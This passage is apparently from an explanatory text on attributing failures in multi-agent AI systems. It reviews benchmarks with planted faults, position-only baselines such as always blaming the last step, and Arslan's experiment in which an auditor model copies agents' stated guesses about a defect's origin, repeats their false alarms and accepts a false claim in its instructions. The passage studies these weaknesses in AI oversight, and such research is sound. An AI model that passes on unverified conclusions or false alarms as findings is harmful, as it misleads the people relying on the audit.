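The planted errors come from *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark whose designers replayed successful runs up to a chosen step and then inserted a fault. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the responsible step is known. BLADE found the responsible step in 80.9% of the planted Magentic-One failures it was tested on, but in only 31.0% of natural failures from the same system.

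In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a much simpler method. Their program learns from labelled failures which words and word fragments tend to mark the decisive step. The table compares it with a Qwen model that was not trained for the task.

| Method | Planted faults | Natural failures collected by Chen and colleagues | Natural failures from Who&When |
|---|---|---|---|
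| RecordRoute | 88.5% | 27.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.3% | 23.9% | 18.3% |
| Random choice | 31.1% | 8.7% | 11.9% |

Length explains part of the gap. The planted runs averaged about 6 steps, while the runs from Chen and colleagues averaged about 27 and so had more steps that could be wrongly blamed. BLADE's accuracy on planted Magentic-One failures also fell to 56.1% when a run had more than seven agent steps.

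Planting a fault may also leave signs that natural mistakes lack. When Duan and colleagues removed the task and masked the words that carried the content, RecordRoute still found 86.75% of the planted steps. It probably recognized many of the faults by their form rather than by what had gone wrong. Guo and colleagues found a more obvious sign in the Magentic-One data, which contained a second copy of each orchestrator instruction. In 636 of 811 runs, the only event that didn't match its copy was the planted fault, so they removed the copies before testing any method.

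An engineer who wants to use such a method on a new system should test it there first. When Duan and colleagues tested RecordRoute on agent systems it had not seen in training, it found the right step in 49.0% of runs, while always choosing the last step would have been right in 49.4%.

### A rule that reads nothing

On some benchmarks, always choosing the last step as the responsible one is hard to beat. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. On three sets of failures, this rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time without using the log's text.

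Most of these agents failed by giving up. No action had ruined the task, so by convention the labels placed the decisive step where the agent gave up, usually at the end. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures, only 66 (11.1%) contained a step after which success was impossible. On failures with such a step, choosing the last step was hardly better than guessing.

They therefore propose reporting a method's lift:

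lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule based on position alone.

On the shorter runs in Who&When, always choosing the first step is right 15.9% of the time. Published methods score between 12.5% and 51.6%, so their lift over that baseline ranges from −3.4 to +35.7 points. The best of them clearly gain accuracy from the content of the log. But none of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif themselves ran on agent logs had a statistically significant lift after correction for multiple comparisons.

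### An auditor that reads the agents' reports

Sometimes an auditor doesn't get a log. If several companies each run one agent, they may share only the reports their agents file, which can include an agent's own theory of what went wrong. Arslan tested how relying on such reports affects an auditor, using a simulated supply chain with six steps: raw material certification, manufacturing, quality inspection, freight, distributor intake and shop intake.

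A separate agent handled each step and could see only what its own software gave it. In half of the runs, Arslan planted one defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document. Each of these runs had a matching run without the defect. An agent that noticed a problem could raise an alarm and report the type of problem, its suspected origin and a description. The agents did not see one another's reports.

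Arslan ran the whole experiment once with GPT-4.1 Mini as the agents and once with Claude Haiku 4.5, making 345,600 requests to each model. A third model, Qwen3-30B, then served as the auditor. It received either the agents' reports or the raw documents from the same runs and had to identify the step where the defect had entered.

Arslan's preregistered hypothesis was that agents told they shared responsibility would be worse at raising the right alarms than agents told they were individually responsible, and that this gap would widen as more companies took part. The gap did not measurably widen for either model. Arslan had also planned the comparison between reports and documents, but only as a description, and had to change the format of the reports from the registered plan. The findings in the next table come from exploratory analyses outside that plan.

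The table shows how often the auditor named the right step in the GPT-4.1 Mini chains. It separates runs by whether any agent had named the true origin in its report.

| What the auditor read | No agent had named the true origin | At least one agent had named it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' reports | 4.1% | 70.5% |
| The same reports without the suspected origin | 45.2% | 55.7% |
| The raw documents | 60.3% | 76.7% |

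The agents had all missed the true origin in 59.5% of these runs. When the auditor had their reports, it did far worse than random guessing among the five possible steps, which would be right 20% of the time. Always naming the fifth step would have been right 31.0% of the time.

The main problem in the reports was the suspected origin they named, not the evidence. Arslan raised the auditor's accuracy from 4.1% to 45.2% by deleting a single clause, "Suspected origin: step N", and leaving every observation in place. The auditor chose a step that some agent had suggested in 94.4% of these runs with the clause, compared with 3.4% without it. Even without the clause, the auditor did worse than it had with the raw documents, so the clause was not the only obstacle.

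Arslan ruled out two simpler explanations. The written descriptions could have given away the right answer once the clause was gone, but this happened in only 4 of 5,864 runs, which Arslan excluded. The model behind the auditor could also have changed in the two days between the tests. When Arslan repeated both conditions in shuffled order, the gain was 41.3 points, almost the same as before.

More capable auditors had the same weakness. On a sample of the GPT-4.1 Mini chains in which no agent had named the true origin, deleting the clause raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%. Arslan fixed the protocol for this test before collecting the data, so its result is stronger evidence than the exploratory one.

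The auditor also passed on false alarms. It never accused anyone in the 7,996 clean runs where every agent stayed silent. In clean runs where an agent had raised a false alarm, it named an innocent company in 34.4% of the GPT-4.1 Mini chains and 62.6% of the Claude chains. An earlier version of the auditor's instructions included the claim that there was a defect, and the auditor accepted this false claim in 62.3% or 83.3% of the silent clean runs, depending on the chain.

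### When hiding the agents' conclusions helps

Deleting the clause has a cost, because the agents are sometimes right. Where at least one of them had named the true origin, the auditor's accuracy fell by 14.7 points without the clause. Let p be the share of runs in which no agent names the true origin. The average effect of deleting the clause is then

p × 41.2 − (1 − p) × 14.7 points.

This is zero when

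p = 14.7 / (41.2 + 14.7) = 26%.

Hiding the agents' conclusions gains about 13 points if the agents miss the true origin in half of the runs, but loses about 9 points if they miss it in only a tenth.

In the Claude chains, deleting the clause raised the auditor's accuracy by 26.7 points in runs where the agents had missed the true origin and lowered it by 9.0 points in runs where they had found it. At those rates, deletion breaks even when the agents are wrong in 25% of runs. They were wrong in 27%, so the auditor's overall accuracy hardly changed, as the formula predicts, rising from 63.2% to 63.5%.

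The balance of gains and losses was different in a second simulation, in which six vendors built, tested and released software. Where the agents had been wrong, deleting the clause gained 47.7 points in the GPT-4.1 Mini chains and 61.1 in the Claude chains. Where they had been right, the changes were −1.7 and +4.0 points, and Arslan could not distinguish either from zero. Hiding the conclusions might therefore have helped overall even if the agents were nearly always right. But the data are also compatible with a loss as large as 13.8 points in the GPT-4.1 Mini chains, in which case hiding the conclusions would help overall only if the agents were wrong in more than 22% of chains.

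The break-even share also depends on the auditor. In the supply chain with GPT-4.1 Mini, the two more capable auditors lost 30.0 and 17.5 points when Arslan hid correct conclusions, so their break-even shares were higher than 26%. To decide whether to hide the agents' conclusions, an engineer has to plant known faults in the actual pipeline and measure how often the agents are wrong, how many points the auditor gains when a wrong conclusion is hidden, and how many it loses when a correct one is hidden.

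### The auditor is downstream too

The agents' conclusions can influence an auditor that reads their reports, just as the Analyst's summary can influence the Decider. Arslan in effect did a matched run of the auditor by deleting one clause. An audit can also add to confidence laundering, because an agent's guess looks more reliable once an auditor has repeated it. Protecting the log against changes doesn't help, because the misleading clause is part of the original record.

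Suppose the Decider says it refused to renew the contract because of late deliveries. An auditor who reads this explanation first may look for late deliveries in the contract file, find a few and stop there. The auditor would then pay little attention to the comments and the Reader's search rule, even if they had changed the decision.

Arslan suggests that agents put their observations and their conclusions in separate fields, so that software can withhold the conclusions from an auditor. The retailer could also ask the auditor for two verdicts, one after reading only the comments, the notes, the summary and the contract file, and another after reading the agents' explanations. This would keep the useful explanations while showing when they had changed the auditor's mind. Arslan did not test such a procedure, and the Analyst's wording, which is part of the evidence, could still influence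 the auditor.

### When there is no single answer

Arslan could score the auditor because every planted defect had entered at a known step. In natural failures, the responsible step is less clear. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the steps that caused the failure in 289 runs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might blame an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another might accept that choice and blame a different step.

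In and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are because they counted reasonable answers as mistakes. When the researchers asked models several times, the answers covered many of the different steps experts had marked. An auditor could therefore report two or three candidate steps, with reasons for each, instead of one verdict.

Which agent gets the blame can depend on how the decisive step is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have been saved until the checker missed the error. Another definition picks the earliest error whose correction would have led to success, which puts the blame on the agent that invented the fact.

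The supplier decision may contain no error. The Reader followed its search rule, the Analyst chose a defensible word, and the Decider used the summary as instructed. One auditor might object to the rule that put the lowest-rated comments first. Another might object to the word "persistent", and a third might find nothing wrong, since complaints are a good reason to reconsider a supplier. Even if they agreed on every entry in the log, they could still disagree about how the retailer should make such decisions.

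All of these benchmarks consist of failed runs, so a high score on them doesn't show that a method can trace influence on a judgement. An engineer could test that ability by planting an influence instead of a fault. For example, the engineer could give the Reader slanted comments in half of the runs, then compare the two halves to measure how far the slanted comments moved the decision on average. The auditor would then have to identify the runs with the slanted comments and the step where the slant entered. The engineer would know both answers, even though it may be unclear whether the supplier deserved to lose the contract.
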